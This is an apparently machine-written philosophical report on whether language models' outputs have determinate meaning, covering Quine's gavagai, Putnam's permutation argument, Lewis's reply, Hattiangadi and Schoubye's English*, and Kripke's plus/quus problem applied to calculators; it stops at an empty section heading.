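# Whether language models' outputs have determinate meaning without normative facts

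## The question and the terms it needs

Someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Spain, and it prints "Madrid is the capital of Spain". The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text which words tend to follow which. English speakers read the printed string as a true claim about a city and a country. Philosophers of language ask what, if anything, makes that reading the right one. The string is a row of characters that could have meant that whales are mammals if English had developed differently. This report uses "output" for such a string, without assuming that it means anything.

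An expression has determinate meaning when the facts make exactly one interpretation of it correct. Philosophers disagree about which facts could do this for a language model's output. Some appeal only to facts about causes, training and function, the sort that natural science studies. Others hold that determinate meaning, for people and machines alike, also requires normative facts, which are facts about how speakers ought to use words.

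This is a question in metasemantics, the theory of what makes an expression mean what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) explains the idea with an anthropologist who studies table manners. She can describe which acts a community counts as rude, and she can also ask what makes these people subject to that code rather than another. Likewise, a semantic theory states that "Madrid" stands for Madrid, and a metasemantic theory explains what makes this so. A dictionary can't answer the metasemantic question because it only gives the meanings of words, which hardly anyone disputes in a case like "Madrid".

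### A sentence in the sand

A string's shape alone does not give it meaning. Hilary Putnam's 1981 chapter *Brains in a vat* opens with an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam thought most people would say, on a little reflection, that the ant has not depicted Churchill, since it has never seen him and did not intend to draw him.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, replace the picture with a sentence. Ants at a picnic happen to form the pattern "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", while a friend called Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same words in a text message. Luke has made a false claim about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this, but the ants have made no claim. A passer-by who reads their trail as a sentence supplies the meaning.

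So a string can match an English sentence letter for letter and mean nothing. The example leaves open which of Luke's advantages over the ants matters. He has intentions, he has read something about Peano, he belongs to a community that uses the name, and he would presumably accept correction from his teacher. A language model shares some of these advantages and arguably lacks the rest. It also differs from the ants in that it produces sentences regularly and for a reason, whereas their trail spelled one by luck.

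### How a model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. Each token has its own vector, a long row of numbers, and the model passes these vectors through many layers of arithmetic. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, billions of them in a large model. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, the vector at each position takes in a weighted mixture of the vectors at earlier positions. The vector for "capital" after "Madrid is the" therefore differs from the vector for "capital" after "venture". At the end, the model assigns every token on its list a probability of coming next.

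Training sets the weights, which start out more or less random. The training program feeds in a stretch of human text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that the human author actually wrote next, and nudges the weights so as to make that token more probable. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it tries to reduce

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

a quantity that is small when the model gave high probability to what the author wrote. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod (2023) describes a close relative of this task, in which the model covers up a word and predicts it, and he points out that the text comes without annotation. Nobody marks "Madrid" as the name of a city.

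Chatbot makers then train the model further on feedback, a stage called fine-tuning. In a common version, people rate the model's answers, and the training program changes the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* lists helpfulness, harmlessness and factual accuracy among the standards that fine-tuning aims at.

To produce an answer, the program around the model samples: it draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. An engineer can sharpen or flatten the odds with a setting called temperature. If the model's raw score for token $i$ is $z_i$, then

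$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

and at a low temperature $T$ the top-scoring token nearly always wins. Suppose, with invented figures, that after "Madrid is the capital of" the token "Spain" gets 97 per cent and "the" gets 1 per cent. Once in a hundred runs the same model, in the same state, starts down a path that might end in "Madrid is the capital of the Community of Madrid", which is also true. A single output is thus a shaky guide to whatever state of the model lies behind it.

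### Three things that "meaning" can stand for

Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that discussions of models get confused because people use "meaning" for several different things, three of which matter here. Conventional meaning is what a sentence means in a public language such as English, whoever produces it. Speaker meaning is what the producer of a sentence means by it on a particular occasion. Content is what an internal state of a person or a model represents.

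These can differ or occur separately in ordinary human cases. Suppose two burglars agree that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" will signal that the police are outside. When the lookout says it into her phone, the sentence keeps its conventional meaning, but she means that the police have come, and there may well be nothing in her head that represents Madrid. A man who mumbles the sentence in his sleep produces English words but means nothing by them. A traveller can think of Madrid without saying anything.

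With a model, the same question can get three different answers. One could consistently hold that the printed string means that Madrid is the capital of Spain, because it is a sentence of English; that the model means nothing by it, because it has no intentions; and that only research on the model's internal vectors can show whether any of them represents Madrid. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the model's words refer to anything, and leave aside whether the model itself does. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask about internal states and the outputs these help to cause, and they add that a system can have states with content without having a mind, understanding or consciousness. Grindrod largely assumes that ChatGPT has no consciousness, general intelligence, beliefs or understanding, but leaves open whether it uses words meaningfully.

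The three senses are distinct, but they may depend on one another. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a sentence has its conventional meaning on an occasion only if the speaker's intention determines which conventions apply. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about the back of a car in British English, and the text alone does not show which dialect is in use. If they are right, a model's sentences are meaningless unless the model means something by them.

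Philosophers also disagree about which sense explains which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out three positions. On the Gricean view, the content of thoughts explains the meaning of language; on the Sellarsian view, the meaning of language explains the content of thoughts; on the Davidsonian view, neither comes first. A Gricean will want to know about the internal states of a model, or of the people around it, before saying anything about its sentences, while a Sellarsian can begin with the public use of words. Neither approach avoids a general scepticism about meaning. Paul Boghossian, whom the entry quotes, observes that the sceptical arguments rely on features of content, not on facts about what has the content, so they threaten anything said to have it.

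### Ways of lacking a single meaning

The ants' trail is meaningless, in that no interpretation of it is correct. An ambiguous sentence instead has more than one meaning. "A bat is stuck in the window", one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, can be about a flying mammal or sports equipment. Vague words, by contrast, have borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives "bald" as a word that seems vague but not ambiguous. "Tall" is also vague, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* notes that there is no absolute answer to whether a man of 180 cm should count as tall.

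Even the sentence about Madrid is slightly ambiguous and slightly vague. "Capital" can also mean money, there are towns called Madrid in Iowa and New Mexico, and nobody could say to the metre where the Spanish city ends. None of this makes the meanings of the words indeterminate. "Bat", for example, is ambiguous because it definitely has each of its two meanings. Meaning is indeterminate when all the facts together do not make any one interpretation correct over its rivals.

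An ambiguous sentence can, however, become an indeterminate output. Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses and either could own them, so there are four readings even if the pronouns refer only to Sita and Maya. A person who writes this normally has one reading in mind. If a model without intentions prints it, Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude, there is no fact of the matter about what was said, and the output is strictly speaking meaningless. The last step looks too quick. A string that English narrows to four readings is still very different from a trail in the sand, and to get from "no single meaning" to "no meaning" they need their more general claim that without intentions no convention applies to the string.

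### No way to tell, or nothing to tell

A listener who overhears the sentence about the bat may be unable to tell which kind of bat the speaker meant, even though the speaker meant one of them. This is underdetermination, where the evidence doesn't show which interpretation is correct. With indeterminacy, there is no fact about which interpretation is correct, so even a perfectly informed listener would have nothing to find out.

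The difference is hard to keep in mind, as an exchange between W. V. O. Quine and Noam Chomsky shows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* recounts it. Quine imagined a linguist who translates a wholly unknown language from its speakers' behaviour alone, and argued that rival translations would fit all the behaviour there could be. Chomsky objected that theories in every science go beyond their evidence, and nobody infers from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine answered that translation has a further problem, because the rival translations would remain even after we settled on one complete theory of nature. He also held that the physical facts fix whatever facts there are, so if they do not fix the correct translation, no translation is the correct one.

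The argument depends heavily on that last premise. If causes, behaviour and training are compatible with several interpretations of an output, one can follow Quine and say that none of them is uniquely right, or one can say that the list of facts is incomplete and add to it. Philosophers who appeal to norms to explain meaning do the latter.

Language models make the choice harder to avoid. An engineer with access to a model can copy every weight, log every input and repeat the computation exactly, which nobody can do with a brain. The engineer may still not understand much of what those numbers do, but it becomes easier to imagine having all the facts about the system and still facing rival interpretations. Saul Kripke's sceptic also assumes full access to the facts when he asks what made a person's past use of "plus" mean addition. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using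 a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies this challenge to language models.

### Correct use and normative facts

A normative fact is a fact about what someone ought to do, may do, or has reason to do. If a company ought to have paid the novelists whose books it used to train its model, that is a normative fact, but the fact that it used their books is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) separates norms that depend on a goal from norms that do not. "If you want to make the hut habitable, you ought to heat it" does not apply to someone who is happy to leave the hut cold. The norms at issue in the debate about meaning are supposed to bind speakers whatever their goals, and to come from the meanings of words alone, not from morals, manners or law.

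This makes it important to distinguish whether a use of a word is correct from whether the speaker ought to use it that way. A word's correctness condition is the condition under which it applies truly to a thing. For example, "capital of Spain" applies truly to Madrid and not to Barcelona. A prisoner who lies to her captors by saying that an empty farmhouse is her friends' hiding place applies "hiding place" incorrectly, but most people would say she did as she ought. One could reply that she had a duty to apply the term correctly, which a weightier duty overrode. Even so, correctness and obligation are distinct ideas, though philosophers dispute whether the correctness of a use implies that the speaker ought to use the word that way.

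Norms might give words their meaning, as the rules of chess make a piece of wood a bishop, or they might follow from meaning that words already have, as a duty to label a bottle follows from the poison in it. If norms give words their meaning, an account of outputs that mentions only causes and functions leaves out the source of that meaning. If norms merely follow from meaning, such an account might still identify the source, but it would have to explain how norms follow from it.

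### Candidate sources of meaning

Five kinds of fact are the main candidates for what fixes an output's meaning. The first is intention, whether the model's, the user's or, as *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* proposes, the designers'. Mandelkern and Linzen look to causal history, the chain that runs from Madrid through generations of speakers and writers into the training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that an internal state also needs a history of selection, in which training kept the state because it carried useful information about the world. The fourth is conceptual role, the pattern of inferences that links "Madrid" to "city", "Spain" and other words. The last is shared norms, which *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) locates in a practice whose members evaluate, correct and justify one another's use of words.

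## Reinterpretation arguments: whether every word could be given another reference

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Quine imagines a linguist who starts with a single word of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". She tests this guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions, and finds that speakers agree when a rabbit is in view and disagree when there is none.

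Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are some undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear that is still on the rabbit, and a rabbit stage, which is a brief stretch of the rabbit's life. People who used "gavagai" for undetached parts, or for stages, would therefore agree and disagree on exactly the same occasions as people who used it for rabbits. Pointing doesn't settle which one is meant, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it and a stage of it.

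The linguist might point first at an ear and then at a foot of the same rabbit, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes would suggest that "gavagai" refers to whole rabbits. But she has to ask in the speaker's language, and behaviour is her only evidence for which of its phrases means "is the same as". A rival translator who thinks "gavagai" means "rabbit part" takes that phrase to mean "belongs to the same rabbit as", which also fits a yes. A speaker who sees a brown rabbit with a white tail rejects "white gavagai", although a white rabbit part is visible. The rival now has to translate "white", when it modifies "gavagai", as "part of a white rabbit". This makes his dictionary clumsier, but it still fits everything the speakers say and do.

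Quine concluded that, because no behaviour settles which of these things "gavagai" refers to, there is no fact about which it is. Children learn words from what other people observably say and do, so he thought that meaning cannot contain anything that observable behaviour leaves open. Philosophers call the result the inscrutability of reference, and Quine applied it to English as much as to the linguist's unknown language. Even so, all the translators agree that "Gavagai!" is what one says when there is a rabbit about.

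### Permuting the world

Quine's rival interpretations all refer to things closely related to rabbits. Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that a word could be reinterpreted to refer to something quite unconnected. In his example, "A cat is on a mat" becomes a sentence about cherries and trees. Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, finds an earlier version of the idea in Gottlob Frege's work of 1893. Button pictures three objects with the name labels "Ajax", "Betty" and "Chad", and a larger label, "is a cat", around the first two. If someone shuffles the objects but leaves the labels in place, "Ajax is a cat" stays true, because whatever object is now at the "Ajax" label is also inside the "is a cat" label.

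The general proof is short. Let $D$ be the domain, the set of all the things that a language talks about. An interpretation $I$ gives each name $a$ a thing $I(a)$ in $D$. It gives each predicate $R$ the set of things that $R$ applies to or, for a predicate such as "is the capital of", the set of ordered pairs. A permutation $p$ sends each thing in $D$ to a thing in $D$, in such a way that no two things go to the same place and every place receives something. The new interpretation $I^*$ is

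$$I^*(a) = p(I(a)), \qquad I^*(R) = \{\langle p(d_1),\dots,p(d_n)\rangle : \langle d_1,\dots,d_n\rangle \in I(R)\}.$$

So each name refers to $p$ of its old referent, and each predicate applies to the $p$-images of the things it used to apply to. The claim is that every sentence has the same truth value under $I$ and $I^*$. To deal with words like "something", it helps to prove a more general claim about conditions with gaps in them, such as "— is the capital of Spain". The general claim is that things $d_1,\dots,d_k$ satisfy a condition under $I$ exactly when $p(d_1),\dots,p(d_k)$ satisfy it under $I^*$. This covers sentences, because a sentence is a condition with no gaps. The proof starts with the simplest conditions and works up.

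- **Simple conditions.** Suppose the names and gaps in a condition stand for $d_1,\dots,d_n$ under $I$. Under $I^*$ they stand for $p(d_1),\dots,p(d_n)$. By the definition of $I^*(R)$, if the first list is in $I(R)$, the second is in $I^*(R)$. The converse holds because $p$ never sends two things to the same place. For the same reason $d_1 = d_2$ exactly when $p(d_1) = p(d_2)$, so "is identical to" behaves as before.
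- **"Not", "and", "or".** The truth value of the whole depends only on the truth values of the parts, which agree.
- **"Something" and "everything".** If some $d$ satisfies a condition under $I$, then $p(d)$ satisfies it under $I^*$. Conversely, if some $e$ satisfies it under $I^*$, then $e$ is $p(d)$ for some $d$, because every place receives something, and that $d$ satisfies it under $I$. "Everything is so" amounts to "it is not the case that something is not so", which the earlier steps cover.

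Now let $p$ swap Paris and Madrid and leave everything else alone.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| "Madrid" | Madrid | Paris |
| "Paris" | Paris | Madrid |
| "Spain" | Spain | Spain |
| "is the capital of" | Madrid–Spain, Paris–France, Lisbon–Portugal, … | Paris–Spain, Madrid–France, Lisbon–Portugal, … |
| "is on the Seine" | Paris, Rouen, … | Madrid, Rouen, … |

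Under the new interpretation, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is about Paris, but it is still true because "is the capital of" now applies to the pair Paris–Spain. "Madrid is on the Seine" is still false because "Madrid" refers to Paris and "is on the Seine" no longer applies to Paris. "Some capital is on the Seine" is still true, but Madrid is now the city that makes it true.

Not quite every word can be given another reference. A predicate that applies to everything, or to nothing, keeps the same extension under any permutation, and so does "is identical to". Barr (1997) pointed out that Putnam's proof of a related claim about predicates fails on finite domains, though he showed that the claim holds on infinite ones. These exceptions don't help to fix the reference of an ordinary name like "Madrid". Button shows in detail, in *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments*,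 that the theorem needs only a very weak theory of sets, so one can't avoid the problem by rejecting the mathematics either.

A more promising objection is that a reinterpretation must preserve more than truth values, because someone who understands a sentence knows when it would be true, not just whether it is. Putnam answered by permuting the objects in each possible world separately, so that every sentence keeps its truth value in every world. Vann McGee replied, as Button reports, that a name should refer to the same thing in every world where that thing exists. This is a problem for the swap of Paris and Madrid. In a world where nobody founded Paris, "Madrid" cannot refer to Paris, so it has to refer to something else if "Madrid is a city" is to stay true. But if numbers exist in every possible world, as many philosophers think, one can swap 7 and 8 in all of them and still meet McGee's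 requirement.

### What the arguments leave out

Quine holds fixed what speakers say and do, above all which sentences they accept in which surroundings, while Putnam holds fixed observation and the truth values of whole sentences. In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) distinguishes "theoretical constraints", which come from everything we believe, including a finished science, from "operational constraints", which come from what we can measure. He says that together they make up the total use of a language, and that this does not single out one interpretation. The philosopher Jody Azzouni stresses that Putnam always discusses these constraints before he permutes anything.

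Putnam did not believe that "cat" might refer to cherries. According to Button, he meant the absurdity of this idea as an objection to realists who think that truth consists in words corresponding to a world wholly independent of minds and theories. Putnam argued that if they were right, nothing could determine which correspondence was the right one.

Quine's argument succeeds only if reference doesn't depend on facts about speakers' minds that never show in behaviour. For Putnam's to succeed, the truth of sentences must be all that ties "Madrid" to Madrid, so the history of the name, for instance, can't help fix its reference. One reply to both is that words get their content from thoughts. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, thinks this is the better order of explanation but suspects that it only moves the problem, since one can still ask why a thought is about Madrid and not Paris.

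### Causes and natural properties

The obvious objection to the swap is that the word "Madrid" is connected to the city in Spain, not to Paris. People used the name for that city, others learned it from them, and our own use goes back to theirs. An interpretation on which "Madrid" refers to Paris ignores this history, so it is wrong even though it gives every sentence the right truth value.

I think most people would say this, and it is a persuasive reply to the swap of two cities. But Button notes that it cannot help with things that have no effects, which is how many philosophers think of numbers, and that nobody has said in general which causal connections are appropriate. Quine's rabbit example shows why the second limit matters. When a rabbit causes someone to say "Gavagai", its ears and its present stage are also among the causes.

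Lewis preferred to look for a constraint on reference in the things referred to. Most possible sets are jumbles, but some things and classes have boundaries that follow real similarities and differences in nature. Lewis, who took the idea from G. H. Merrill, held that these are more eligible to be what our words refer to. Eligibility comes in degrees. His example of a poor referent is the combination of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe, though he can still refer to it. Eligibility also has to be weighed against other considerations, so an interpretation can assign a few poor referents if that makes many more of our beliefs true.

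On Lewis's proposal, the swap makes the reference of the predicates worse, but not that of the name, since Paris and Madrid are equally natural things. "Is on the Seine" now applies to Rouen, a number of other places on the river, and Madrid, which is several hundred miles to the south. That class is less natural than the old one, and so are the classes now assigned to "is north of", "has a metro with" and thousands of other predicates. The proposal also bears on "gavagai", since "part of a white rabbit" looks like a poor candidate for the meaning of a simple colour word.

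Button objects that this sounds like an article of faith. No one has explained how to tell how natural a property is, and nothing guarantees that exactly one interpretation comes out best. I would not rely much on naturalness alone to choose between a rabbit and a rabbit stage. But Lewis doesn't need a single best interpretation in every case. He accepts that reference can be moderately indeterminate, between candidates that have a lot in common, and denies only that it is radically indeterminate.

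### More theory to reinterpret

Putnam's answer to any such proposal was to apply the permutation to the proposal itself. Suppose someone says that "Madrid" refers to Madrid because Madrid is causally connected, in the right way, with our uses of "Madrid". After the swap, "Madrid" refers to Paris, and "is causally connected with" applies to Paris and our uses of "Madrid", so the sentence "Madrid is causally connected with our uses of 'Madrid'" is still true. Putnam concluded that the causal theory of reference is just more theory, which every candidate interpretation already makes true.

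Lewis replies that this misstates the constraint. The causal theorist requires an interpretation to assign to "Madrid" the thing that is in fact causally connected with uses of "Madrid", rather than to make the sentences of the causal theory true. The swapped interpretation does not meet this requirement. Reinterpreting "ten tonnes" could make the sign on a weak bridge true, but the bridge would still collapse under a ten-tonne lorry. Likewise, whether a causal connection holds does not depend on how the words describing it are interpreted.

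Lewis traces Putnam's mistake to applying a method that works well on a small scale to the whole language at once. A detective says that Jack the Ripper did certain things, and thereby gives the name "Jack the Ripper" to whoever did them. This works as long as the words in the description already refer. If we say that all our words refer to whatever makes our total theory true, we have no old words to rely on, and almost any world contains enough things to make almost any consistent theory true under some interpretation. Adding a further theory about causes would indeed be useless if this were the only way for words to get their reference, but Lewis concludes that it is not.

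He also explains why the rejoinder is so hard to beat in conversation. When someone explains how words can have determinate reference, the sceptic asks how the words in that explanation got their reference. The rules of the exchange let the sceptic repeat this question forever, whether or not the explanation is correct.

Lewis sees one better reason for taking Putnam's side. If people make a theory of reference true by deciding to use language that way, then the constraint really is something we say or think, and it can be reinterpreted along with everything else we say or think. Lewis replies that we do not get to decide how reference works. This commitment also matters for philosophers who think that norms fix reference, because "Speakers ought to apply 'Madrid' to Madrid" stays true under the swap if "ought to apply" is reinterpreted too. They therefore need Lewis's distinction as much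 as causal theorists do, and they will find it harder to use if the norms are only speakers' stipulations. The permutation argument alone gives no reason to prefer norms to causes.

Bas van Fraassen argued in 1997 that Lewis didn't need a theory of natural classes, because the paradox goes away once we remember that a language has users. He has a point, since an English speaker who wonders whether "Madrid" refers to Paris is already using both names. But while the reader of a language model's output clearly uses English, whether the model does too is part of what is in dispute.

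### A community that speaks English*

Toward the end of their paper, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that the people who write a model's training text speak English*, a language with the syntax of English but a wildly different interpretation. They say the model would "plausibly" learn the same weights and give the same outputs to the same prompts if everything else, including the statistics of the text, stayed the same.

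The "plausibly" is more cautious than necessary if the English* speakers write the same texts. Given the same strings in the same order, the same starting weights and the same random choices, the training program computes the same final weights. The quantity that training reduces does not depend on what "Madrid" refers to.

The argument depends on whether people who spoke such a language would write the same texts. Reassigning the references of English words at random would make most sentences in an atlas false, so honest authors would write different atlases. The permutation theorem supplies a version of English* that avoids this. Its speakers use "Madrid" for Paris and apply "is on the Seine" to Madrid, Rouen and so on, as in the table. The same sentences are true in their language as in ours, so their atlases can match ours word for word and be just as accurate. They would use predicates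 that nobody else would bother with, but the model is trained only on their texts. Fine-tuning would not expose the difference either, because a rater who rewards true answers in English* rewards the same strings as one who rewards true answers in English.

The statistics of text, and the weights that a model derives from them, therefore do not by themselves fix what the model's words refer to. An engineer with only a complete copy of the weights could not tell whether "Madrid" in the output refers to Madrid or to Paris, and the weights contain no fact that settles it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point beyond cities, writing that a transformer has no way of knowing whether its vectors encode language, amino acids, somebody's browser history or the brain activity of a fish.

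Something outside the weights may still fix the reference. The two models have the same weights but different pasts, since one learned from people writing about Madrid and the other from people writing about Paris. Similarly, a photograph of one identical twin is of that twin even if it matches, dot for dot, a photograph the other could have sat for. Even if the weights don't fix reference, concluding that nothing does requires showing that facts outside the weights are irrelevant, which Mandelkern and Linzen deny when they say that a model's inputs are forms with histories of referential use.

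English* is only part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case. They use it against Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who suggest that a model's outputs have derived meaning, much as a photocopy does, partly because the model is causally sensitive to whether a string is intelligible. English* is supposed to show that the model is sensitive only to stand-ins for intelligibility. I doubt that it shows this, because a string that is intelligible in English is also intelligible in English*, even though its meaning differs between the two communities.

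A photocopier would also produce the same marks from an English* page as from an English one, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful. So a machine's output can have a meaning that the machine doesn't respond to at all. They can correctly reply that a photocopier preserves the text and a model doesn't. That difference is important, but their conclusion then depends on it rather than on English*.

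### Adding images

Many current models train on pictures as well as text. In one common method, the training program adjusts the model's weights until the model can predict a photograph's caption from the photograph. This seems to supply what the text-only model lacked. If "Madrid" keeps appearing in captions for pictures of Madrid, the word apparently can't refer to Paris.

Whether this is right depends on what the pictures are supposed to contribute. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that the model receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, which the program cuts into tokens and turns into vectors. If the only requirement is that the captions come out true, the permutation can meet it. In English* the phrase "is a picture of" applies to a photograph of Madrid and the city of Paris, so "This is a picture of Madrid" is true in English* of the same photographs as in English. English* speakers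 therefore caption their photographs as we do, and the model again learns the same weights, so pictures used in this way only add more theory that can be reinterpreted.

But a photograph is also caused by light from what was in front of the camera, and no reinterpretation of "is a picture of" can make light from buildings in Madrid come from Paris. Someone who accepts causal constraints on reference can therefore say that pictures give a model a second connection to the city, shorter than the one through other people's words. This connection depends on where the images came from. A computer-generated image with the same pixel values would train the model equally well but would not supply the connection, unless whoever made it worked from pictures of Madrid.

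Some rival interpretations remain even if causal links help fix reference. Every photograph of a rabbit is also a photograph of undetached rabbit parts and of a rabbit stage, so a model trained on a billion captioned photographs of rabbits is no better placed than Quine's linguist to determine which of these "rabbit" refers to. Video doesn't help, because it adds only movement, which the linguist could already see. Numbers can't be photographed, since a picture of seven apples shows only the apples, and someone who swaps the referents of "7" and "8" can reinterpret "the number of" to keep the same sentences true.

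## The plus and quus argument applied to machines

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke describes a rival interpretation that matches the usual one on every sum a person has done so far but differs on the next. This is unlike swapping the referents of a speaker's "7" and "8", which would leave the speaker accepting all the sums that other people accept. Kripke found the argument in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, though he warned that Wittgenstein might not have approved of how he put it.

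### What made "plus" mean addition

Imagine a woman who has done plenty of addition, but never with a number as large as 57. Most people's limit is higher, but everyone has one, because nobody lives long enough to add every pair of numbers. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125.

A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. He agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, but he doubts that she has ever used "plus" for addition. Perhaps she used it for quus, which Kripke defines as

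$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

All her past answers are correct on either interpretation. If she meant quus and wants to keep using the word as she always has, the right answer is 5.

Kripke thinks this suggestion is obviously false. If so, some fact must make it false, and the sceptic asks the speaker what that fact is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic lets her cite any fact about her behaviour or her mind. He also grants that her memory is perfect, so she can't blame a failure on missing evidence. He asks about the past only because the two of them have to understand the words they are using now. If no fact settled what she meant in the past, the same is true of what she means now.

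Her past use of "plus" can't be the answer, since Kripke chose quus to fit it. She might say instead that she was following an instruction to count out a heap of marbles for each number, push the heaps together and count the result. But the sceptic can reinterpret "count" as well. Perhaps she meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the original heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case the result is 5. Any instruction she gives to explain "count" will contain further words or symbols, and he can reinterpret those too.

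Even if meaning addition has a feeling of its own, that feeling contains nothing about 68 and 57, and someone could have it and still answer 5. A mental picture has the same weakness, since imagining a patch of green doesn't settle which new objects are similar enough to it to count as green.

She could also point out that addition is simpler than quus. Simplicity is a good reason to prefer one hypothesis to another when the hypotheses are about some fact, but the sceptic claims that there is no such fact here. Kripke also doubted that anyone had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity.

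### What she would have said

A disposition is what something would do under given conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. A glass, for example, is fragile even if nobody drops it. The dispositional answer to the sceptic is that the woman meant addition because she would have said 125 if anyone had asked her for 68 + 57. This rules out quus as Kripke first defined it.

But her dispositions are finite too. If the numbers have enough digits, she will die before she finishes reading them. Kripke therefore redefines the rival function to agree with addition for every pair of numbers small enough for her to have a disposition to add them, and to give 5 for all larger pairs. Her dispositions fit addition and this new function equally well.

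Her defender can reply that she would give the sum of any two numbers under ideal conditions, with a long enough life and a big enough brain. Kripke answers that nobody knows what would happen to a person whose brain had grown to that size. She might go mad, or start answering 5. The defender could more safely say that she would give the sum if she had the means to carry out her intentions. That is true if she intends to add, but the sceptic is asking what makes it true that she intends to add.

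The other objection is that if people meant whatever function their answers follow, nobody could be disposed to get a sum wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who reliably answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. We want to say that she means addition and is bad at it, but on this account she means a function whose value for 6 and 5 is 10, so she has made no mistake.

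Many people would withdraw a wrong answer if someone laid out the right number of marbles, but some would repeat the error, and a confident enough teacher can talk a child out of a right answer. A dispositionalist who appeals to such corrections therefore has to decide which of a person's dispositions count, and can't choose the ones that lead to the correct sum without assuming that the person means addition.

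Kripke also objected that dispositions concern what a speaker will say, not what she ought to say. Many philosophers reject that claim, but the problems about finitude and error don't depend on it. They require only that some answers are correct and others incorrect.

Neither problem clearly refutes dispositionalism. Physicists accept descriptions of how a ball would roll without friction, though no one has seen such a ball. A dispositionalist might similarly hope for a theory of the brain that separates the mechanism for adding from the tiredness and distraction that interfere with it. This looks easier with a calculator, since an engineer can draw the adding mechanism and identify a flat battery as the cause of an error.

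### Kripke on calculators and computers

Kripke discussed machines in a long footnote in the 1982 book and in lectures in 1984. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, works from a transcript of the lecture in Austria, in which Kripke argued for himself rather than as Wittgenstein's interpreter. His target was functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. For example, a mechanical adder and an electronic adder can both carry a one, the first by turning a gear and the second by sending a pulse. Some functionalists say that multiplying in one's head is likewise running a certain program, which other hardware could also run. Kripke asked what makes a program the one for multiplying.

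The program can't multiply every pair of numbers. Brains and computers have limited memory, and Kripke explained in the lecture that a machine with a fixed amount of memory, called a finite automaton, can add but can't multiply. It can add two numbers digit by digit from the right by remembering only whether to carry a one, but to multiply them it has to keep track of more as the numbers get longer.

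A Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, can multiply any two numbers. But it is an abstraction, more like a program than a device, and any physical thing that runs it will sometimes go wrong and will eventually stop working. Burgess shows why this matters by introducing "nultiplication". The nultiple of two numbers is their product if both are smaller than some enormous number $N$, and otherwise it is 0. Everything a calculator ever does fits nultiplication as well as it fits multiplication. For $N$, Burgess suggests a power of ten safely greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. $N$ should be far greater than that, because encryption software routinely multiplies numbers hundreds of digits long, but a number with more digits than there are particles would be large enough.

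Most people would answer that the calculator multiplies because it would give the product of any two numbers if it had enough memory and didn't malfunction. Kripke's response, which Burgess calls the most crucial point in the discussion, is that malfunctioning is not a physical property like mass or temperature. A device malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, so whether it has malfunctioned depends on which program it is supposed to run. A calculator that answers 0 to a gigantic multiplication has malfunctioned if it is supposed to be a multiplier, but not if it is supposed to be a nultiplier.

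Jeff Buechner describes a circular problem in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011). To tell which function a machine computes, we have to idealise its behaviour by setting aside its breakdowns, but we can't tell which events are breakdowns until we know which function it computes.

This rarely causes trouble in practice, because we know what the designers wanted. They built the calculator to multiply, so an answer of 0 is a fault. Kripke asks us instead to imagine a machine that fell from the sky. A physicist could predict every movement of its parts and still find no fact about which movements are mistakes.

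As Burgess puts it, no designer has told us what the human brain is for either. He thinks functionalists miss this because "function" can mean either what a thing naturally does or what somebody intends it to do. An artificial heart's purpose is to pump blood because its inventor gave it that purpose. In Burgess's view, a natural heart just pumps blood, and animals with hearts tend to survive. Many philosophers of biology disagree and say natural selection can give an organ a purpose without a designer. If they are right, there may be a standard of malfunction that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

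### A wire that carries ten pulses

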